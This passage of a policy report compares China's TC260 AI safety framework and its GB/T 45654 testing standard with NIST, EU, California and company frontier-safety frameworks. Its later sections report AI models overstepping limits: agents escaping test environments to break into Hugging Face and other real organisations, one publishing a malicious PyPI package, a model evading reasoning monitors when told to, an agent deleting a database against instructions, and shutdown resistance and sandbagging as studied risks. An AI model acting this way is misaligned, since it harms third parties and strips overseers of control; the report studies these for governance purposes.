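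| Questions to answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Of these pass marks, only the 90% for answers also appears among the standard's requirements. The others come from an appendix of reference methods.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a provider can't reach 90% by adding a filter that deletes bad answers before the user sees them. This makes the answer test closer to a test of the model than of the deployed service, although the standard is about services. Separate clauses cover the service itself and require the provider, for example, to screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material.

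### What a pass means

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks combined, with no minimum for any one of them. Suppose an assessor writes the minimum of 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism and puts them in a bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and a model that fails all 25 loses only 2.5 percentage points.

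The refusal test has a higher pass mark but the same weakness. If a bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a draw of 300 contains about 12. A model that answers all 12 and refuses the rest scores 96% and passes. An inspector could still object, because the standard also has a general rule that models must refuse obviously extreme questions, but would have to look beyond the score to see the problem.

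Accuracy carries even less weight. The two accuracy risks need only 40 questions between them, or 2% of the smallest permitted bank. In its tests, CAICT found hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. Taken at face value, these rates mean the models would fail a test with a 90% pass mark if every question were factual, but they can pass this one because most of its questions cover other topics.

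The minimum counts for all 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so whoever prepares the bank can choose the subjects of the other 870. Two providers could therefore both report 93% on quite different tests.

GB/T 45654 measures how often a model gives an unacceptable answer. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for mildly biased or unhelpful answers, but not for weapons, where one working recipe matters more than 999 refusals. Research laboratories that run dangerous-capability evaluations instead test whether a model, at its best, can do something that would enable severe harm.

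### Inherent risks checked on paper

GB/T 45654 addresses many of the Framework's inherent risks through duties that it does not score. A provider must regularly inspect its model for backdoors, audit the software components it uses, and monitor inputs for injection attacks. It must train and test the people who label its data, and someone other than the labeller must review the work. It must also keep its training environment separate from the one that serves users.

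Assessors check most of these duties by reading documents. For backdoors, they review the provider's technical plans and training records to see whether it has a detection method and has used it. The reference method doesn't include searching the model for backdoors. A provider with a poor detection method and tidy records could therefore pass. This is one of the testing gaps that Wang Zhiwei, the CAC official, wants closed.

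The checks on data sources go further. If a provider collected its own training data, assessors pick at least 1,000 items and look for records of when and where it got them. They then check 100 items for material that the owner had expressly forbidden anyone to collect. For data with personal information, they look for evidence that the people concerned consented or that another legal ground applies. These checks test a real sample, but for compliance with the law, and they reveal little about how the finished model behaves.

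The standard sets a pass mark for content risks but relies mainly on paperwork for several of the defects that TC260 considers inherent in the technology. This is partly because a bad answer is easy to recognise, while there is no agreed way to prove that a large model contains no hidden trigger.

### Who tests, and when

Providers do most of the testing. They assess a service before filing it, and they must have a procedure for reassessing it in-house after "important" updates. The standard doesn't define "important". Regulators and independent evaluators may also use the standard as a reference.

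Providers often use a model that another company trained. CAICT points out that such providers usually don't know enough about the model's data and parameters to control inherent risks effectively. They can add a knowledge base or a guardrail afterwards, but under the answer test in GB/T 45654 they are responsible for the model's raw output, which they may be unable to improve without retraining the model or choosing another one.

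### The industry ministry's benchmark

The other camp in Chinese standard-setting began work on its own test in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that a research centre under MIIT was recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The centre argued that existing frameworks don't meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needs a standard testing platform to support compliance.

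The planned benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It would combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which software sends a program many unusual inputs to find the ones that make it fail. The targets include hallucination, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

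Under the notice, the benchmark would cover 31 risks in five categories, the same counts as in GB/T 45654. The match is probably not a coincidence, because the same centre, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, helped draft that standard. If the lists are the same, MIIT is mainly adding better methods for measuring risks that TC260 had already chosen. That would still help, because robustness and jailbreak tests would quantify weaknesses that GB/T 45654 mostly leaves to monitoring and document review. But the benchmark was only a plan with a call for partners, and none of its six dimensions clearly covers weapons knowledge or loss of control.

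It also won't be the only benchmark. CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, describes tests by an industry alliance that cover content safety, data security and ethics. CAICT complains that the industry has no authoritative common system, and that institutions' results are hard to compare because they use different methods, datasets and measures. Another benchmark will solve this only if institutions adopt it in place of the others.

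### Three factors and five levels

The tests measure whether a service meets a minimum. Grading is meant to determine how much protection an application needs. According to SESEC, version 1.0 of the Framework mentioned only the grading of AI systems, and version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading risks by three factors: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. The scheme grades risks as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. In version 3.0, TC260 kept the three factors and called for countermeasures that match the grade.

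Sheehan and Singer found the scheme fairly high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". They note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it, so a health authority would have to work out what the levels mean in a hospital.

For example, suppose a company sells an AI system that reads patients' records and test results, then suggests a diagnosis and a drug dose to the doctor. The system runs in 300 hospitals.

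The scenario raises the grade because a mistake can kill someone. GB/T 45654 lists medical information among the services that need higher safety standards. The level of intelligence is in the middle of the range, because the assistant interprets complicated evidence but can't prescribe or give drugs, and a doctor makes the decision. The scale also raises the grade, since one systematic dosing error could reach patients in 300 hospitals before anyone noticed a pattern. An assessor would probably choose "major", the fourth level, though one who trusted doctors to check every dose could justify "considerable".

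What a provider must do in response to a risk grade is less clear than the grade itself. For medical services, GB/T 45654 requires protection appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario, and assessors check that the provider's technical plan includes it. The standard does not specify what that protection should be, so one company might require a second doctor's approval for dangerous drugs, while another might only display a warning.

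Suppose the company uses the same model at the hospital's appointment desk. The worst likely outcome is a missed visit, and the grade falls to low or moderate. If the company instead lets the model control an infusion pump without supervision, "extremely serious" becomes plausible, even though the model's tendency to hallucinate is the same in all three products.

### The draft grading standard of July 2026

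On 15 July 2026 TC260 published a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. It is for the developers and operators of those applications. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year should probably be 2026, which would make the period 60 days.

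Under the draft's revised scheme, an application's type depends on its scenario, task and intelligence. Tasks include content generation, decision support and autonomous control. Scale of use is no longer one of the three main dimensions, though it could still count when an assessor judges how bad the damage might be. The grade depends on how likely a risk is to occur and how severe its impact would be. There are still five levels, and if several grades could apply, the strictest is used.

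An assessor would first rate each of the medical assistant's risks separately. A wrong dose might rate "major", because models hallucinate often enough to make it fairly likely and it could be fatal. A leak of patients' records might rate "considerable", and a gradual loss of diagnostic skill among doctors "moderate". The assistant as a whole would then rate "major", because the less serious risks don't lower the overall rating. This is a clear advantage over the averaging in GB/T 45654.

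The draft also lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. These domains mostly describe where harm appears. Derivative risk is still part of one domain, but inherent risk has no domain of its own. A hallucination would be classed under information if it misled a reader and under the physical world if it injured a patient.

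TC260 is adding detail sector by sector. China Briefing lists a practice guide on application security from January 2026, a companion guide on ethics from May, and July calls for participants to draft documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

### Sorting by origin, grading by application

The Framework sorts risks by their source but grades them largely by how people use AI. Scenario and scale describe deployment, and level of intelligence is the only factor that mainly describes the technology. The draft standard also grades applications.

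This is reasonable for most inherent risks, since a hallucination does little harm until someone relies on it. It works badly for a model whose main danger is what it enables strangers to do. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody can yet know its scenario or scale, and by the time anyone does, the developer can't recall the copies. A powerful model that a company uses only internally has a small scale and perhaps a harmless official purpose, so its application could receive a low grade even if the model could help someone make a pathogen.

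Grading could instead be based on where a risk originates. Jia and colleagues, who consider existing classification and grading schemes fragmented, rate the main inherent and application risks of language models as high, medium or low. They use a modified form of DREAD, a software security method that scores a threat by factors such as the damage it could do and how easily someone could exploit it. This approach grades the risk itself before anyone specifies a product, but it gives less guidance on what a particular hospital should do.

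### Can "level of intelligence" be a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), for instance, is designed to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without further mitigation. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm, with mitigations and responses specified in advance.

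Level of intelligence, as the draft standard defines it, has some of the features a threshold needs. It covers autonomy as well as capability, and autonomy matters a great deal for loss of control. TC260 also wants countermeasures to follow from the grade. Under the strictest-grade rule, a very capable system could receive a high grade even in a harmless-looking setting, if assessors interpreted the rule that way.

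General intelligence is the wrong measure for several of the worst risks. A specialised protein-design model may be unable to converse or act on its own, yet help a bioweapons programme more than a chatbot that is far more capable overall. A useful threshold would have to name a specific ability, specify a test for it, and state what the developer must do once a model passes the test.

Timing is another problem, because a threshold for frontier models has to apply during development or before release, while an application grade has to wait until someone has chosen an application. The draft's reliance on probability also makes it hard to use for rare disasters. CAICT notes that companies struggle to calculate the likelihood of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. Assessors who can't estimate the probability can't complete the grade, and may be tempted to enter a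 very low one.

Level of intelligence could become a capability threshold if TC260 or a sector regulator tied it to specific abilities and tests. As a general grading factor, it distinguishes an autonomous agent from a simple chatbot better than it detects a dangerous model.

### Self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks

Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system with three layers to state media: self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. According to China National Radio, Li also said that the content and scope of tests change as the technology develops, with periodic assessments and emergency tests throughout. Li's academy helped write version 3.0, so this is a drafter's account of how the system should work.

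Regulators can also use the Framework itself, although it has no legal force. In the interview published by 杭州网, Wen Yuheng called it a ruler against which supervisors can measure companies. Wen added that companies that follow it voluntarily may earn more trust from customers.

The first layer, on which the others depend, may be the weakest. CAICT reports that companies' ability to test themselves is uneven, and that specialised tests for sensitive fields such as finance and medicine cover few situations. It calls the available methods for identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate. Hallucination and bias are hard to quantify in a standard way, and a result from one setting may not recur in another. Wang wants stronger rules and technical tools for risks that span both data security and personal information protection.

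Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that China had a growing number of organisations that evaluate AI safety, but that its system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. They also cautioned that the science of measuring such risks was immature everywhere.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research centre that translated GB/T 45654, finds it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Regulators have strong leverage when a provider files its service, but they then have a fast-growing number of models to oversee. China Briefing counts more than 700 generative models on the CAC's register by the end of 2025, and another 48 services joined in March 2026. Li gave no figures for how many registered models regulators spot-check. Under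 the standard, providers carry out the next assessment themselves after an important update.

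## Where American, European and company frameworks draw the line

The US standards agency, EU lawmakers and the companies that build the most advanced models each use their own rule to sort risks. No American or European body has the same role as TC260, and no single Western document corresponds to its Framework.

### NIST: risk in a setting

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. An assessor can rarely estimate either for a model on its own, because both depend on who uses it, for what purpose and with what checks. NIST also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that appear in real use.

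NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital could apply them to the assistant that suggests drug doses, the earlier example of Chinese risk grading. To govern, the hospital decides who is accountable for the assistant, how much risk it will tolerate and how staff report problems. To map, it describes which doctors will use the assistant, for which patients, and what a wrong dose could lead to. To measure, it might compare the suggested doses with those of experienced pharmacists. To manage, it ranks the risks, decides whether to go ahead and plans how to switch the assistant off. The hospital governs throughout and repeats the other steps when the system or the setting changes.

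An organisation maps the setting first because the setting determines which failures are worth measuring. The same model at the appointment desk would need different tests. NIST therefore has no list of inherent risks, but it does list characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, security, explainability and fairness. Several of these are the opposites of inherent risks on TC260's list.

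In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that names twelve risks the technology creates or makes worse, including "confabulation" (NIST's word for hallucination), help with weapons, leaks of personal data and environmental damage. NIST also distinguishes three levels at which a risk may exist: the model or system, a particular application, and the wider "ecosystem", as when many organisations rely on one model and all make the same mistake.

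These levels closely resemble TC260's inherent, application and derivative risks. But NIST uses them to describe risks rather than sort them into categories, and the same risk can exist at all three levels. NIST lists its twelve risks without grouping them. An official who wanted to connect the Chinese categories to an American document could start with the levels, but would have to decide where each of the twelve risks belongs.

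### The EU's high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act has one track for systems with sensitive uses and another for powerful general-purpose models. On the first track, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that already need outside inspection, such as many medical devices. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose is on a list that covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, justice, and elections. Unless a listed system profiles people, its provider can avoid the label by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts documents.

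Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy and security. These engineering duties address many of the risks that TC260 calls inherent, but they apply only once someone has chosen a sensitive use for the system. A small, old model that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, even though a far more capable one that writes advertising copy is not.

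The EU track resembles TC260's draft grading standard, which also grades the application. The main difference is that the Chinese draft has five levels and the EU track has a single legal line.

### Systemic risk

Lawmakers needed the other track because a general-purpose model has no single use to classify. Under the Act, a "systemic risk" must meet three conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers.

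The set of risks that meet the definition changes as frontier models advance. An ability that only one model has today may be ordinary in two years, and a risk that comes from ordinary abilities no longer qualifies, however harmful it is.

"Most advanced" is hard to apply, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A provider can contest the presumption.

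Compute is a crude measure of risk, and it is getting worse. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act. In a statement published with the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to raise it or consider thresholds based on capability.

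Signatories of the chapter must always assess four risks:

- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Weapons:** the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

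They must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter's examples include major accidents, discrimination and concentration of power. A risk deserves more attention if it could develop faster than people can respond, set off other risks, or be impossible to reverse.

The chapter lists the causes of these risks separately, as "sources". They are 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do), and 13 affordances and other conditions, which mostly concern what the model can access and how the provider releases it.

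| Type of source | Examples in the chapter | Closest place in TC260's version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Making weapons, hacking, evading oversight, automating AI research | Spread over all three categories |
| Propensities | Hallucination, bias, unreliable performance, misalignment with human intent | Mostly inherent |
| Affordances and other conditions | Access to tools, number of users, level of human oversight | Mostly application, or the grading factors |
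| Affordances and other conditions | Removable guardrails, poor explainability, weak infrastructure security | Inherent |

Much of what TC260 calls an inherent risk is therefore only a source of risk in the EU chapter. TC260 treats hallucination as a risk in its own right, while providers following the EU chapter consider it only if it could contribute to harm on a very large scale. A test report on hallucination could satisfy a Chinese assessor but provide only part of the assessment that the EU's AI Office expects from providers.

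Although the law defines systemic risk by scale, under these duties providers mostly measure capability, which brings the EU close to the companies' own method. For each of the four risks, a provider must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require and leave a safety margin for errors in testing. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has dealt with the problem.

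### Company thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to evaluations and safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve developers with such policies. Most are American, but they include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

The companies focus on selected risks. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "tracked category" only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

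Requiring that testers can measure a capability leaves out some serious dangers. OpenAI lists a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown or deliberately underperform in tests under "research categories", which it studies but doesn't yet tie to thresholds of their own. TC260's version 3.0 includes similar behaviour whether or not anyone can measure it well. A company is probably right not to promise action based on a measurement it can't make, but the lack of a threshold doesn't mean the risk is low.

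Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Version 3.0 of its framework added a level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced "tracked capability levels" to catch less extreme risks sooner. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google also committed to protecting its models better against theft by insiders and well-funded criminals.

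Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists "capability or usage" thresholds. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The concern is that such a system could sabotage the company's work, for example by manipulating how its successors are trained. A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if the company gave it more access.

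### From threshold to safeguard: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a threshold works in practice. OpenAI defines two risk levels, High and Critical, for each category it tracks. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

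OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark on which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

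The experts' tests are the best evidence here. A perfect benchmark score shows mainly that the benchmark has become too easy, whereas the threshold concerns real, well-defended systems.

The safeguards address two ways in which the same ability could cause harm. A criminal might misuse Astra, so OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added automatic filters and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. On one set of attempts to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for Sol. Astra might also take unauthorised action itself. During an earlier cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a simulated version of that evaluation with decoy targets. Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

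The distinction between misuse and a model acting on its own is close to TC260's distinction between application risk and inherent risk. But TC260 classifies risks by origin from the start, while OpenAI first tests a single ability and considers where the harm might come from only when it chooses safeguards.

The process also has weaknesses. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which did not yet exist. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest run, while smaller-scale work continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, announced the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests, developed the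 safeguards and judged them sufficient, and hardly any outsiders could have checked that judgment in the two days between the announcement and the release.

One safeguard is also weaker for Astra than for Sol, the previous model. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from adversarial tests of this kind. Across OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

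OpenAI now pays more attention to risks that arise before release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before they continue it. GB/T 45654, which covers services for the public, doesn't apply at this stage.

### California's catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore meet the EU's presumption but not California's definition.

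Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
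- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires a minimum level of harm from a single incident, and a cause that appears on its list. It therefore excludes damage that builds up across many small events, such as gradual job losses. The list omits voter manipulation. It apparently also omits cyberattacks that a human hacker directs closely with a model's help, because the cyber item concerns models that act without meaningful oversight. The EU's definition of cyber offence includes such attacks.

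One document can still serve both laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes most of its text from the EU chapter and adds passages for SB 53. It also shows how specific a risk tier can be. In one version, a model reaches the cyber tier when it succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR offers this threshold only as an example, but a laboratory in any country could test a model against it.

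### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific review by a large international group of experts and has no legal force. It groups risks into malicious use, which includes weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation; malfunctions, which include unreliable behaviour and loss of control; and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

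The report's categories of malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk resemble TC260's application, inherent and derivative risks, but they divide risks differently. Malicious use requires intent to harm, whereas TC260's application risk also covers honest mistakes by users. An attacker who poisons training data acts maliciously, but TC260 classes the result as an inherent risk. The report's grouping is closer to that of Jia and colleagues, the Chinese researchers who classify incidents by whether an outsider deliberately triggered them.

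The Western documents also use "systemic" in different senses. In the report it means a broad effect on society, while in EU law it means a large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The report classes three of the four risks named in the EU chapter (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) as malicious use and the fourth, loss of control, as a malfunction, so none of them is in its systemic category. A Chinese translator who used one term for both senses would mislead readers about as badly as an English translator does with "inherent".

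### Intrinsic and extrinsic factors

The closest Western match to the Chinese rule comes from research on loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates "intrinsic" factors, which are a system's capabilities and propensities, from "extrinsic" ones. The extrinsic factors are deployment context, affordances (the tools and resources available to the system) and permissions (what its operators authorise it to do).

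Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its cloud servers. The agent's skill at writing code and its tendency to ignore warnings are intrinsic. Its connection to the servers is an affordance, and its authority to delete them without asking is a permission. The company can withdraw that authority far more easily than it can change the agent's tendencies.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on extrinsic factors because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could cause a loss of control or how strong they would have to be, so policymakers can't yet regulate by capability with much confidence. They can, however, keep AI out of some critical settings and limit its tools and permissions to what the task requires. These limits may not hold. As Stix and colleagues concede, companies will have strong reasons to give capable systems more access, and a very capable system might persuade people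 to grant it.

The Missing Boundary study, described in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), supports the distinction. Researchers recorded 1,800 runs by AI agents, varying how hard the task pushed the agent towards its goal, how far the rules had weakened, and whether the agent had an opportunity to do something unsafe. Agents caused effects outside their permitted area only when the rules had weakened and they had a real opportunity to do something unsafe. When the researchers restored the rules, these effects disappeared.

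Most tests of this kind can't separate the two sets of factors. They measure how often an agent crossed a boundary, but few distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones. If one laboratory reports 5% and another 20%, the second may have tested a worse agent or a less secure environment. This seems a bigger problem for exchanging results between China and other countries than whether laboratories classify the result as "inherent" or "malfunction".

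Intrinsic and extrinsic factors only partly match the Chinese categories. TC260's inherent category also includes data, chips and supply chains, which Stix and colleagues don't treat as intrinsic. It mostly lists defects, whereas intrinsic factors include capabilities that the developer may have worked hard to achieve. TC260 also sorts separate risks into categories, while intrinsic and extrinsic factors are two parts of the same risk, and a loss of control normally needs both.

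### What they share and where they disagree

Among the frontier documents, the EU chapter, SB 53 and OpenAI's framework all cover weapons and cyberattacks. All three also address loss of control in some form, though OpenAI's framework does so mainly through self-improvement and its research categories. The EU chapter and the company frameworks follow a similar sequence. They identify a severe outcome, find the capability that could lead to it, test for that capability and add safeguards before going further. NIST's framework and the EU's high-risk track instead begin with a particular use of AI.

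None of the American, European or company frameworks has a category called "inherent risk" in TC260's sense. Version 3.1 of Google's framework has a section called "Inherent Risk Assessment" between the sections on identifying and mitigating risks. Its position suggests that "inherent risk" has its usual risk-management meaning there, the risk before controls are applied. A Chinese reader could easily mistake it for TC260's category.

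The documents differ most clearly in how much harm they require for a risk to count as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion could be catastrophic under California's SB 53 and still fall well short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence, and handles SB 53's definition in separate documents. EU lawmakers set no figure.

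The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. The EU chapter and Google's framework both include harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns persuasion to other policies, such as the company's limits on political campaigning. The EU's four named risks include nuclear and radiological weapons, while OpenAI only studies them as a research category.

Frameworks that share the term "loss of control" can apply it to different events. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deleted a database after its user had told it not to change any code. Read literally, the EU chapter might count this as loss of control, because the user couldn't reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined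 the term more narrowly, as AI being outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues also assessed 40 scenarios from the literature and found 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. Eight described great but containable damage and four described something close to human extinction, so none was as minor as the deleted database.

Companies that agree on a danger may still measure it differently. OpenAI judges how much a model helps novice weapon-makers against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI of 2023. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level of self-improvement is whether a model produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI progress has doubled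 in speed, plausibly because of automated research. A model that tripled the speed of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

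## The same four risks under each framework

Four cases show how much the differences between frameworks matter in practice: a model that leaves its test environment and enters real systems, a model that can help with a biological weapon, an open-weight model whose users remove its safeguards, and a chatbot that produces politically prohibited content. This section uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to represent the company policies and includes Google's framework where it differs.

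### A model that leaves its test environment

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, which dated from January.

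All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. No prompt specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

In the fullest account, the fictional company instructed staff to install a software package that didn't exist, so Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,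 then stopped when it realised the target was real.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real did little to change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have been lucky, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

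Both explanations fit the Framework. TC260 mentions both flaws and configuration errors in the test environment in its box on such escapes, under inherent risk. It adds weak isolation and real-time monitoring as contributing conditions in the overlapping application entry on autonomous cyberattacks. The inherent-risk entry draws attention to the model, while the application entry also draws attention to whoever runs the test environment.

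An organisation that followed NIST would first ask which systems are in scope for the exercise, what the model can reach, and who is watching. The closest of NIST's twelve generative AI risks is information security. Following NIST might well have exposed the open connection, but it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the recklessness.

Under the EU chapter, the incidents are relevant to both cyber offence and loss of control. The European Commission seems to favour the loss of control label, since it convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". Stix and colleagues, who require a significant impact on the EU market, would probably consider these incidents too small. OpenAI would measure the hacking ability against its cybersecurity thresholds, but it has no thresholds for related tendencies such as resisting shutdown.

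The most useful test doesn't depend on how a framework labels the risk, so a laboratory in Beijing could run it and classify the result as "inherent". Anthropic has added this test, a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no solution within the permitted systems. In one version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates are an uncertain guide to real behaviour.

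### The AI Act's research exemption

It is harder to establish who must act at this stage. The EU AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, clarifies that this includes product-oriented research, so a company keeps the exemption even if it intends to sell the model.

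The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk begin once a model is on the market. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. Anthropic's incidents occurred during evaluations it regularly runs before release. On this reading, the Act does not cover either company's tests.

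Lawyers have several replies. One is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this exclusion applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The exclusion was presumably written for deliberate trials, so it does not fit an accident well. It would better fit a separate case described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

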